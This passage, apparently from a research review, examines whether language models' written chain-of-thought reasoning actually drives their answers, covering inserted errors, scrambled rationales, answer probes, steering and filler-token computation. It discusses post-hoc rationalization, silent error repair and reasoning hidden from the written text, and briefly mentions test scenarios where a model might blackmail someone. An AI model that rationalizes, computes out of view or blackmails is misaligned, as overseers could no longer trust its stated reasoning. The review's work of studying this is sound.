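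They also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, using task difficulty and error type to predict propagation. Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that the model explains, type for 0.8% and the combination of the two for 0.4%. These figures understate the role of type, because the hardest category in this analysis, multistep arithmetic, contains only numerical errors. The model therefore can't be used to compare the two types on the task where they differ most. The explained variation is also roughly a tenth of the total, based on the reported counts.

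MMLU gives cleaner evidence that errors propagate more often on harder questions, because the question format and the types of error stay the same across subjects. Errors propagated 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where Gemma normally got 93% of the questions right, and 52.2% of the time in college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right. Each of the five text alterations also propagated more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

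Some of these wrong answers may not come from the content of the inserted step, since any disturbance might make a model fail a question it can barely answer. Jia and Mu checked how many of the new words in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. Wrong continuations reused more of them than continuations that ignored the error, but on BIG-Bench Hard both shares were tiny (1.7% and 0.8%).

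The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high as well. Two people labeled a small random sample by hand and found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. The scoring software had marked some correct answers wrong when they were words or letters. The annotators found propagation in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases, so the order of the three sets stayed the same.

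The size of the numerical errors made little difference. Adding 1 to a number in multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, and more than doubling the number did so 64.5% of the time. The position of the error had a moderate effect across all three sets. Errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through, partly because more steps can build on an early error.

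The low rates for the DeepSeek model need a separate explanation. This model writes a long private rationale and then a shorter solution for the user. Jia and Mu put the errors into the solution and left the rationale intact, so the model could still use it. Its results therefore don't show what happens when the error is in the rationale itself.

### Reasoning models

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors into the long rationales of nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models worked on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. The researchers interrupted each rationale at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. They then had the model continue eight times, and counted it as having recovered if at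 least five of the answers were right.

The table gives the median change in the length of the rationale across the nine models, not counting the inserted text.

| Change | Median effect on length |
|---|---|
| Harmless next step written by another model | +6% |
| Everything so far reworded | −37% |
| Random characters mixed into the last step | +18% |
| Last step replaced by a paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
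| Wrong next step | +16% |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% |
| Last step replaced by the start of reasoning on another topic | +35% |

Most models recovered nearly every time from most of these changes. Larger models did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps into the logic rationales, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B got 99.8% of its answers right after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

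Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models, including the smallest, had solved. These were easy for a model like QwQ-32B, and Gemma also recovered nearly every time on easy problems. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict with Gemma's 64.5% error propagation on multistep arithmetic, where the problems were harder relative to the model. We can't infer from the high recovery rates what a reasoning model does at the limit of its ability.

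Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been right, since they were written by a language model told to make them plausible but false. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The supposedly wrong step, that 500 plus the number equals nine times the number minus 12, is correct (the number is 64).

Recovery made the rationales longer. The paper reports average increases of more than 200% after inserted Wikipedia text, but two models with increases of over 600% account for much of that. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a harmless step, so its extra text wasn't a response to errors.

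Models often recovered by expressing doubt. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery in the United States, one wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the two-digit number it had been working on. In unaltered rationales, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning before them. This share rose sharply after most changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" after the change helped most when the inserted text was about another topic. On the logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when that text came early in the reasoning. It added less than one point after a wrong step, from which most models already recovered.

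The style of a reasoning model's rationale can affect its accuracy even when the logic is sound. Rewording kept the meaning in 92–98% of the rationales checked, yet it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including those that introduced false statements. The reworded text expressed doubt less often (in 7% of sentences), and the models carried on in the same confident style and usually stopped sooner. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rewording made almost no difference, but their model wrote four sentences and rarely had anything to go back and check.

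The researchers also had one model finish another's altered rationale. Recovery depended far more on which model was continuing than on which had written the earlier steps. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time when continuing the smallest model's text. The smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time when continuing QwQ-32B's text, only slightly more than the 65.3% it managed with its own.

### What a recovery shows

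A model may reach the right answer after a wrong step because it detected the error or because it didn't use the step. If it writes "wait, 32 + 42 is 74", it has evidently read the wrong step. If it continues with 74 and no comment, it may have worked out the sum again from the question, in which case it didn't need the written step, or it may have detected the error and corrected it silently.

*Fragile Thoughts* contains an example of each kind of response. When a solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini used the 54 and got the problem wrong. When another contained the error 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33. Mistral Large, given the same error, wrote that it would check the solution for mistakes and then used 33 without mentioning the 89.

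Cases like the last one are hard to classify. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge whether Gemma had ignored an error or corrected it. The share of recoveries it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. Human annotators were much more consistent with each other, and they reclassified 86 of 119 supposed corrections as ignoring the error. In one disputed case, the inserted error was that "not True" is true, and Gemma then correctly evaluated "not True and False" as false. The expression is false either way, so the correct answer doesn't show whether Gemma noticed the error.

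Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on school word problems. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it. They then sorted the recoveries, in which the model still answered correctly, into open ones that mentioned the error and silent ones that did not. All three models recovered more often when a number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. With the larger errors, GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, while the other two models mainly made more silent recoveries.

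The size of the error affected how often Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 recovered, so at least some silent recoveries must involve reading it. Jia and Mu found no such effect in Gemma, but their largest errors only slightly more than doubled a number, which is much less conspicuous than adding 101 to a number in a school problem.

GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number appeared earlier in the text, less often when the error was in a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. This fits the high recovery rates of reasoning models, whose long chains of thought may contain the right number several times before the error.

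Silent repair may be less common outside such experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search that found no cases of a model correcting an error of its own without comment, except on problems the models had probably seen in training. Inserted errors may be easier for a model to overcome than its own, because they contradict what it would otherwise have written.

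### Is inserted text too unnatural?

A model may also disregard an inserted sentence because it doesn't sound like the model's own reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) tests this with scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The researchers first inserted sentences they had written or taken from other models, or from the same model in a different context. These had almost no effect on the model's behavior. The researchers then had the model rewrite a sentence many times from the same point in its reasoning, and used versions with the meaning they wanted. Those sentences changed its behavior more, and in the expected direction.

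If the same holds for arithmetic, tests with inserted errors underestimate how much models depend on their own steps. It probably doesn't hold to the same degree, since an artificial false sum cut small models' accuracy by more than half. A decision about blackmail depends on many considerations, which can easily outweigh one odd sentence, whereas a calculation may need one particular number.

Jia and Mu accept that the errors they insert are unnatural, but point out that models often continue from text they did not write, such as search results, the output of other programs or reasoning that someone has edited. For those uses, the relevant measure is how outside text affects the model.

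### Where the answer stands

Some experiments show the model a complete rationale with an error in it, without cutting it off. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that copying can look like reasoning in these experiments. Many GSM8K rationales end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of the rationale, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the last steps came from the answer printed there.

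Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line independently.

| Accuracy | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted reasoning, right answer line | 95% | 98.7% |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer line | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted reasoning, wrong answer line | 2% | 4.7% |

Without a rationale, Qwen 2.5 3B solved 6% of the problems. Against that baseline, corrupted reasoning with the right answer line has a retained gain of 95%, but almost all of that gain could come from copying the last number. Sound reasoning helped a little when the final line was wrong, because the models sometimes answered from the reasoning instead.

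Larger models relied more on the reasoning. When sound reasoning ended with a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated that answer every time, Phi-4 (14B) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so 1% of the time. Qwen 2.5 32B was right 94% of the time in this condition but only 30% of the time when given the question alone, so it must have been using the reasoning.

Continuation tests avoid most of this problem because they cut the text before the final answer, but they don't avoid it when the inserted error itself states an answer. On MMLU, Gemma went wrong 31.0% of the time after a confident claim that a wrong option was correct, but only 8.5% of the time after a contradicted premise. When Jia and Mu inserted claims about the answer into Llama's GSM8K rationales, Llama wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the problem as solved. A false number in the middle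 of a calculation usually gives the model no final answer to copy, yet Gemma still went wrong 64.5% of the time after such errors on multistep arithmetic.

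## Whether models use what their reasoning says

If inserting a wrong number into a model's reasoning changes its answer, the model must have used that number. It is harder to tell what a model uses when nobody has altered its reasoning. In Leah's problem, a model might write 32 + 42 = 74 and then need the 74 to reach 39. Or it might arrive at 39 before writing anything, and write the sums only because a rationale normally comes before an answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case computation and the second rationalization. A model may also need some text before its answer because it learned to answer in that format, even if it doesn't use what the text says.

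Deleting the rationale both removes the content and disrupts the format, so it can't separate these possibilities. Researchers therefore scramble the text, replace it with neutral filler of the same length, or keep only some of the steps. They also look inside the model for signs of an answer before the reasoning starts.

### Scrambled rationales

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, scrambled complete rationales that three models had written and gave them back to the same models. They also supplied the opening words of an answer, such as "Thus, the answer is", to make the model answer at once. When DeepSeek V3.1 was given neither a rationale nor these opening words, it solved 46% of AIME 2025 problems because it reasoned again. When it was given the opening words but no rationale, it solved none.

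| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, OLMo 3.1 32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, OLMo 3.1 32B | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 35.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
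| GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.0 |
| CodeElo (programming), OLMo 3.1 32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| CodeElo (programming), gpt-oss-120b | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| CodeElo (programming), DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 |

On AIME, two of the models did as well when the words of the reasoning were shuffled as when they were in order. But the shuffled text still contained the answer, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and shuffling words leaves such numbers intact. Masking every digit cut accuracy to zero, while masking every letter raised it by 4.7 points. So on AIME the experiment mostly tests whether a model can find an answer in a text, not whether it needed the steps to work one out. The models weren't just picking the most frequent number, though, because accuracy stayed the same when the researchers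 inserted a false answer three times as often as the true one.

Programming is a better test because no single word contains the answer. Shuffling the lines of the rationale lowered OLMo's score by 10 points and gpt-oss's by 7, although the paper's abstract reports a drop of less than 0.5 points. Shuffling the words reduced OLMo's score to almost zero. On GPQA's science questions, models given rationales with shuffled words kept 42% to 71% of the gain that unshuffled rationales gave over no rationale.

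*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports similar results for a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, when given its own correct rationales for GSM8K problems. The model gave the right answer 82% of the time with the steps shuffled, 77% with the words shuffled and 15% with the tokens shuffled. A Qwen model was right 67% of the time with the steps shuffled, but about 80% of its errors came from continuing a numbered list instead of answering, which is a problem with format rather than lost content.

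Models may also use a finished rationale differently from one they are still writing. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B after each step of their own GSM8K rationales and asked for the answer. After the early steps, the models could give the answer in fewer than 5% of cases, and accuracy rose gradually with each step. The steps evidently helped produce the answer, even though such models tend to copy the final line when given a complete rationale.

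### Attention to shuffled sentences

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used shuffling to study attention instead of accuracy. They measured how much the final answer token attended to the rationale with its sentences in order and with them shuffled. If a model attends to the rationale only because of its position, the order should make no difference. They report a drop in attention for each version, without defining exactly what baseline they used, and take the gap between the two drops as a sign that the model reads the content.

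| Gap in percentage points | Sentiment | Common sense | School science | GSM8K | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 19 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Basu and Chakraborty count a gap of at least 7 points as evidence that a model reads its reasoning. They say they chose this threshold because the results have a natural break there, but the table contains a 6 as well as two 7s, so there is no break. The two 7s are the larger models' GSM8K results, which exactly meet the threshold. Each figure comes from only 50 examples, and the paper gives no margins of error.

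The difference between the smallest model and the other two is more convincing, since it appears on all five tasks. The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that DeepSeek-R1 engages most with the content, because DeepSeek-R1's average gap is 9.8 points and Qwen3 8B's is 10.0.

Attention also doesn't show that the model used what it attended to. Qwen3 0.6B had no gap on GSM8K, but the paper reports that deleting one sentence changed its answers there 55% of the time.

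### Neutral filler

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a decision instead of a question with a fixed answer. An assistant following a group conversation has to decide whether to speak now, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. With reasoning turned off, their main model, Qwen3 8B, spoke at nearly every opportunity, including 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, it spoke at 23% of those moments, but it also missed more of the moments when it should have spoken.

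The researchers then cut each rationale off halfway and asked for a decision, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, which is how the model behaves when it doesn't reason. Disrupting the format was enough to cause this shift, so the truncation figure overstates how much the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning.

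The content of the reasoning still had some effect. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less certain, because it ranged from −7 to +11 points across six versions of the model that the researchers trained further with reinforcement learning. The experiment also counted changed decisions whether they were right or wrong, so it can't show how much accuracy the content added.

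### Which steps are enough

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of reasoning steps that still leads to the right answer. They tested five reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems.

1. They kept problems that a model solved with a rationale but got wrong at least four times out of five without one.
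2. They removed every step that stated the answer or was enough to produce it alone.
3. They found the shortest opening part of the rationale that still gave the right answer at least four times out of five.
4. They deleted further steps from this part, starting with those that had the least influence on later steps. They reversed a deletion if the model then failed, or if the remaining text became too unlike what the model would write.

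Between 18% and 31% of the steps in the opening part of the reasoning were enough to reach the answer. On MATH-500, for example, gpt-oss-20b wrote 68 steps on average. If the steps were kept in order from the start, it needed roughly the first 43 to reach the answer, but about 13 of those 43 were enough on their own.

The first two conditions make this good evidence that the models used the content, because they couldn't solve the problems without reasoning and couldn't copy the answer from a single step. But the second condition excluded many problems. After the steps that gave away the answer were removed, the three DeepSeek models solved only 33–47% of the problems they had solved before. On the rest, the models may have been copying a stated answer, or removing those steps may also have removed the decisive calculation.

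The choice of steps mattered less than one might expect. Deleting steps in random order left 22–33% of them, only slightly more than the careful method. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the steps by reading the rationale, 31–43% remained. Many different subsets of the steps can probably support the same answer.

That would also explain a null result in the same paper. Nikankin and colleagues deleted one step at a time, replaced it with filler, reworded it, or replaced its internal activations with an average, leaving the rest of the rationale intact. In the vast majority of cases, the change had no meaningful effect on the answer, because the model could recover what it needed from other steps. A test that deletes single steps can therefore miss content that the model uses.

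Basu and Chakraborty ran such a test on 16 models and got very different results for some of them. They deleted one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and, separately, showed the model the question with only one sentence of that reasoning.

| | Deleting one sentence changed the answer: sentiment | GSM8K | One sentence was enough: sentiment | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 98.2% | 80.3% |
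| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 39.8% | 91.3% | 44.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The evidence doesn't firmly support the conclusions that GPT-5.4's reasoning has little effect on its answers and that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 use every step. GPT-5.4 could see the question, so it could have worked out a missing step again. The figures for o4-mini seem to reflect a fault in the test. The sentiment task has two possible answers, so even a model that guesses should match its earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time. It probably often returned no answer that the scoring program could read.

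The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which the paper presents as a model that needs steps but whose accuracy doesn't depend on their content. It scored 3% on sentiment when told to answer directly and 79% with steps. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 3% can't be due only to an inability to judge reviews without reasoning.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If a probe can predict the model's final answer before the model has written any steps, that answer may already be fixed.

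Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All the questions had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the rationale, averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

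$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations on that question point in the direction *w*. The measure of the probe's quality is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced the rationales for the models' correct answers with "..." or with rationales that implied the opposite answer. All figures in the table except the AUC are averages over the five models.

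| Task | Accuracy without → with steps | AUC before the steps | Answers changed by "..." | Answers changed by opposite rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% → 80% | 0.99–1.00 | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | 86% → 86% | 0.99–1.00 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72% → 82% | 0.81–0.96 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% → 78% | 0.69–0.88 | 6% | 32% |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly on tasks where steps added almost nothing to accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where the model has to combine several statements about the order of objects. Gemma 2 9B was an exception, because it gained 24 points from steps on logical deduction, more than any other model, yet its answers there were also the easiest to predict.

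Even when a probe can predict a model's answer before the steps, the model may still need the steps to reach it. On sports questions, the probe's AUC for Gemma 2 9B was 0.96, but replacing the model's rationale with "..." changed 52% of its answers. The probe may pick up features of the question that usually go with one answer, such as an iPhone in a sentence about the Second World War. Cox and colleagues think it detects general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer.

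One way to check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the question. Cox and colleagues don't report this comparison, but Mendi and Bent made it in their conversation task. Before the reasoning, their probe had an AUC of 0.66, hardly better than the word classifier's 0.63. It was no better three quarters of the way through, then rose to 0.98 at the end. On longer conversations there was a modest early signal. After they fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, so training can move the decision from the reasoning to the prompt.

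The late rise is ambiguous because the rationale may already state the decision by then. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns about this kind of problem and distinguishes signs of the final answer from signs of what the model is about to write. It cites work in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end.

Probes can also detect which steps matter. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish essential steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, even before the model had generated the later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, was right at most 60% of the time.

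### Pushing a model toward the other answer

To find out whether the direction *w* affects the answer or merely predicts it, Cox and colleagues added multiples of *w* to the model's activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. This often reversed answers that had been correct, and more often than equally strong steering in an unrelated direction. The difference was clearest in the two largest models. In the smaller models, steering in unrelated directions also changed many answers, up to about half, as one would expect if strong enough steering makes a model guess.

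The steered models still wrote rationales. When one was asked whether Lionel Messi could plausibly have shot a free throw, steering made it write the false premise that Messi is a basketball player and then answer yes. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible, a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises.

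Cox and colleagues emphasize these two patterns, but answers that combined both were more common than either alone. In a random sample of 200 reversed answers, GPT-5 mini judged that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. It found only a false premise in 47 and only a conclusion that didn't follow in 40, and it mistakenly labeled the other 5 as sound. When it judged the same texts again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

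The invented premises are better evidence for rationalization, because steering the model toward an answer also changed its argument. Cases like the limes are weaker evidence, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer and may have pushed it directly toward the word "no", regardless of its reasoning. Stopping the steering before the final answer could settle this, but they did not test that.

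The results were much weaker for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe still worked well on anachronisms but considerably worse on the other three tasks. Steering changed barely more answers than an unrelated push did, even on anachronisms. They suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the rationale itself, which would fit how such models are trained, but results from one model are limited evidence.

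### Which tasks fit which reading

The evidence of rationalization is strongest for quick judgments, such as spotting an anachronism or deciding whether an action is socially acceptable. The models in Cox's experiments needed no reasoning steps for these, and their answers could be predicted before they wrote any. Yet on anachronisms, they usually changed their answers when the rationale implied the opposite. A bad argument may therefore do no harm when it supports the answer a model already has, but it can do harm when it points to a different one.

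In mathematics, the evidence suggests that models use their written steps to compute the answer. When Garcia stopped small models' reasoning early, they didn't yet have the answers to school problems, and Nikankin's reasoning models failed on harder problems until they had the right steps. This agrees with the finding that inserted errors propagate more often on tasks that are harder for the model. A flawed step can still be harmless if the information it should have provided appears elsewhere in the rationale.

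Sports and logical deduction fall between the two. Steps raised accuracy on both by about ten points, but the probes still did better than chance before the first step. The models may have initially leaned toward an answer, which the steps then confirmed or corrected. On logical deduction, replacing the rationale with "..." changed few correct answers, which suggests that the steps mattered mainly when the initial leaning was wrong.

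We can't tell from these studies how often models rationalize in ordinary use, because each study used problems that favored its result. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that required reasoning, while Cox and colleagues used short questions with two possible answers, which a model can often answer without step-by-step reasoning.

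## Length and extra computation as rival explanations

Flawed rationales might also help just by being long, because each extra token lets the model do more computation. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no gain when they replaced rationales with dots, but some newer models answer better after filler tokens, and theoretical work suggests why.

### Width and depth

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed stack of layers. At each token, every layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) from what the layer below computed for that token and earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the top layer's vector at the last token.

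*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compares the computation added by filler tokens with that added by written reasoning. A model with *L* layers processing *K* tokens does *K* computations in parallel in each layer, but only about *L* in sequence, each building on the last. Adding *M* filler tokens raises the number of parallel computations in each layer to *K* + *M* but leaves the number in sequence at about *L*. Writing *M* tokens of reasoning raises the number in sequence to roughly *M* × *L*, because the model feeds each token it generates back into its first layer.

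Suppose a text lists 20 handovers of a parcel between children, in random order, and asks who has it at the end. A four-layer model that follows one handover per layer gets only as far as the fourth handover. It could get further by joining handovers in parallel, into pairs in the first layer, fours in the second, and so on, but four layers would still cover only 16. Dots provide more places to do this work but no extra layers. If the model instead writes down each holder's name in turn, it has to follow only one handover at a time.

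In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. If that number grows in proportion to the length of the input, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, such as one that tracks several cups as they swap places. If the number can grow as any polynomial of the input length (its square or cube, say), the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

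Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length. Under standard conjectures, this class excludes tracking the cups and checking whether a network connects two points. A transformer with blanks can solve such problems if it also runs the same layers repeatedly, which gives it the depth it lacked.

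These theorems describe what an idealized transformer could compute with the right parameters. They don't tell us whether training would find those parameters.

### Small models trained to use filler

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which dots should help. In their 3SUM task, the model receives a list of items such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to say whether any three add up to 00 when added digit by digit without carrying. Here 10, 73 and 27 do. A model can solve this in parallel by using each dot's position to add one pair of items and check for a third that brings the total to 00. The answer is yes if any position finds one.

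In "Let's Think Dot by Dot" (2024), Pfau et al. trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero, with or without a string of dots before the answer. On lists of 12 items, it was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% of the time without them, which is close to guessing. On lists of six items, it didn't need the dots. In a second task, the model counted pairs that sum to zero in a disguised list, and the filler included a repeat of the list. The best accuracy in five runs was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps, so filler kept 91% of the gain from written steps.

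The 3SUM model learned to use dots only when half of its training data contained written solutions that split the problem into the same parallel sums. After training on dots alone, it got about 71% on 14-item lists, no better than without dots. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use dots either. The steps in ordinary reasoning mostly depend on each other in this way, and Pfau and colleagues thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

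Goyal and colleagues used a more general kind of training, inserting a special "pause" token at random places in ordinary web text. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on this text, then fine-tuned them on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. The larger model beat a normally trained one on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read, and 8 points higher on CommonsenseQA, but on GSM8K accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning helped less, and on only about five tasks, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Giving a normally trained model extra periods instead of pauses had no effect.

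The pattern of gains differs from that of chain-of-thought, which helps most with multistep mathematics. However, models this small usually gain nothing from writing steps, so they can't show how much of a large model's benefit comes from extra computation.

### Filler in models of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and told them to answer immediately. In one version, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. This filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 46.1% to 53.3%. GPT-5.2 gained 2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had no measurable gain.

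The prompt said that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and this statement alone might have raised accuracy. To check this, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the statement without the filler, and accuracy stayed at 45.8%. With the filler but no statement, it was 50.4%. Dots and lorem ipsum text worked about as well as numbers. Repeating the problem five times also raised accuracy, including for some models that gained little from filler.

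In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows six of the models.

| Accuracy, no filler → filler | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
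| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but this figure is less reliable. The researchers wrote the start of the response for most models but could not for this one, so the result may partly reflect which responses they could count. The newest model, GPT-5.5, already scored above 98% on both tasks without filler.

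The kind of filler mattered more here than in Greenblatt's test. Counting did not help Qwen3 235B, but some of the other 16 kinds did. Lists of animals or colors reduced Qwen3.5 397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on filler did not give Qwen3 235B a lasting ability to benefit from it.

Other tasks produced larger gains. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used questions with a known intermediate result, such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon?"

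| Accuracy, no filler → filler | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations to solve in turn | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The last task requires a short sequence of operations. If *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, then *da* is 81, and 3*da* − 79 is 164. Filler can help here because the sequence is short enough to fit within the models' dozens of layers. The theorems rule out such help only for sequences that keep growing with the input.

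### What the model does during the filler

Brauer and colleagues translated the model's internal vectors at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled. When the model had to add two numerical facts, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the total did not.

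They also took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the question the activations came from 13% of the time. The dots were identical in both questions, so the model must have stored information about the particular question at those positions and used it.

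On the equations, when the model answers without filler, the intermediate values form one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they form in the same order of layers but are spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. As the theory predicts, filler thus seems to extend the model's ordinary way of answering immediately rather than act as a silent version of the written steps.

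Filler can help a model even when the model doesn't use it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3 235B from receiving any information from the earlier text. The gain from filler remained on multiplication problems prompted without examples. The model can't have used the filler positions to compute anything about the numbers, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

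### Longer rationales in the prompt

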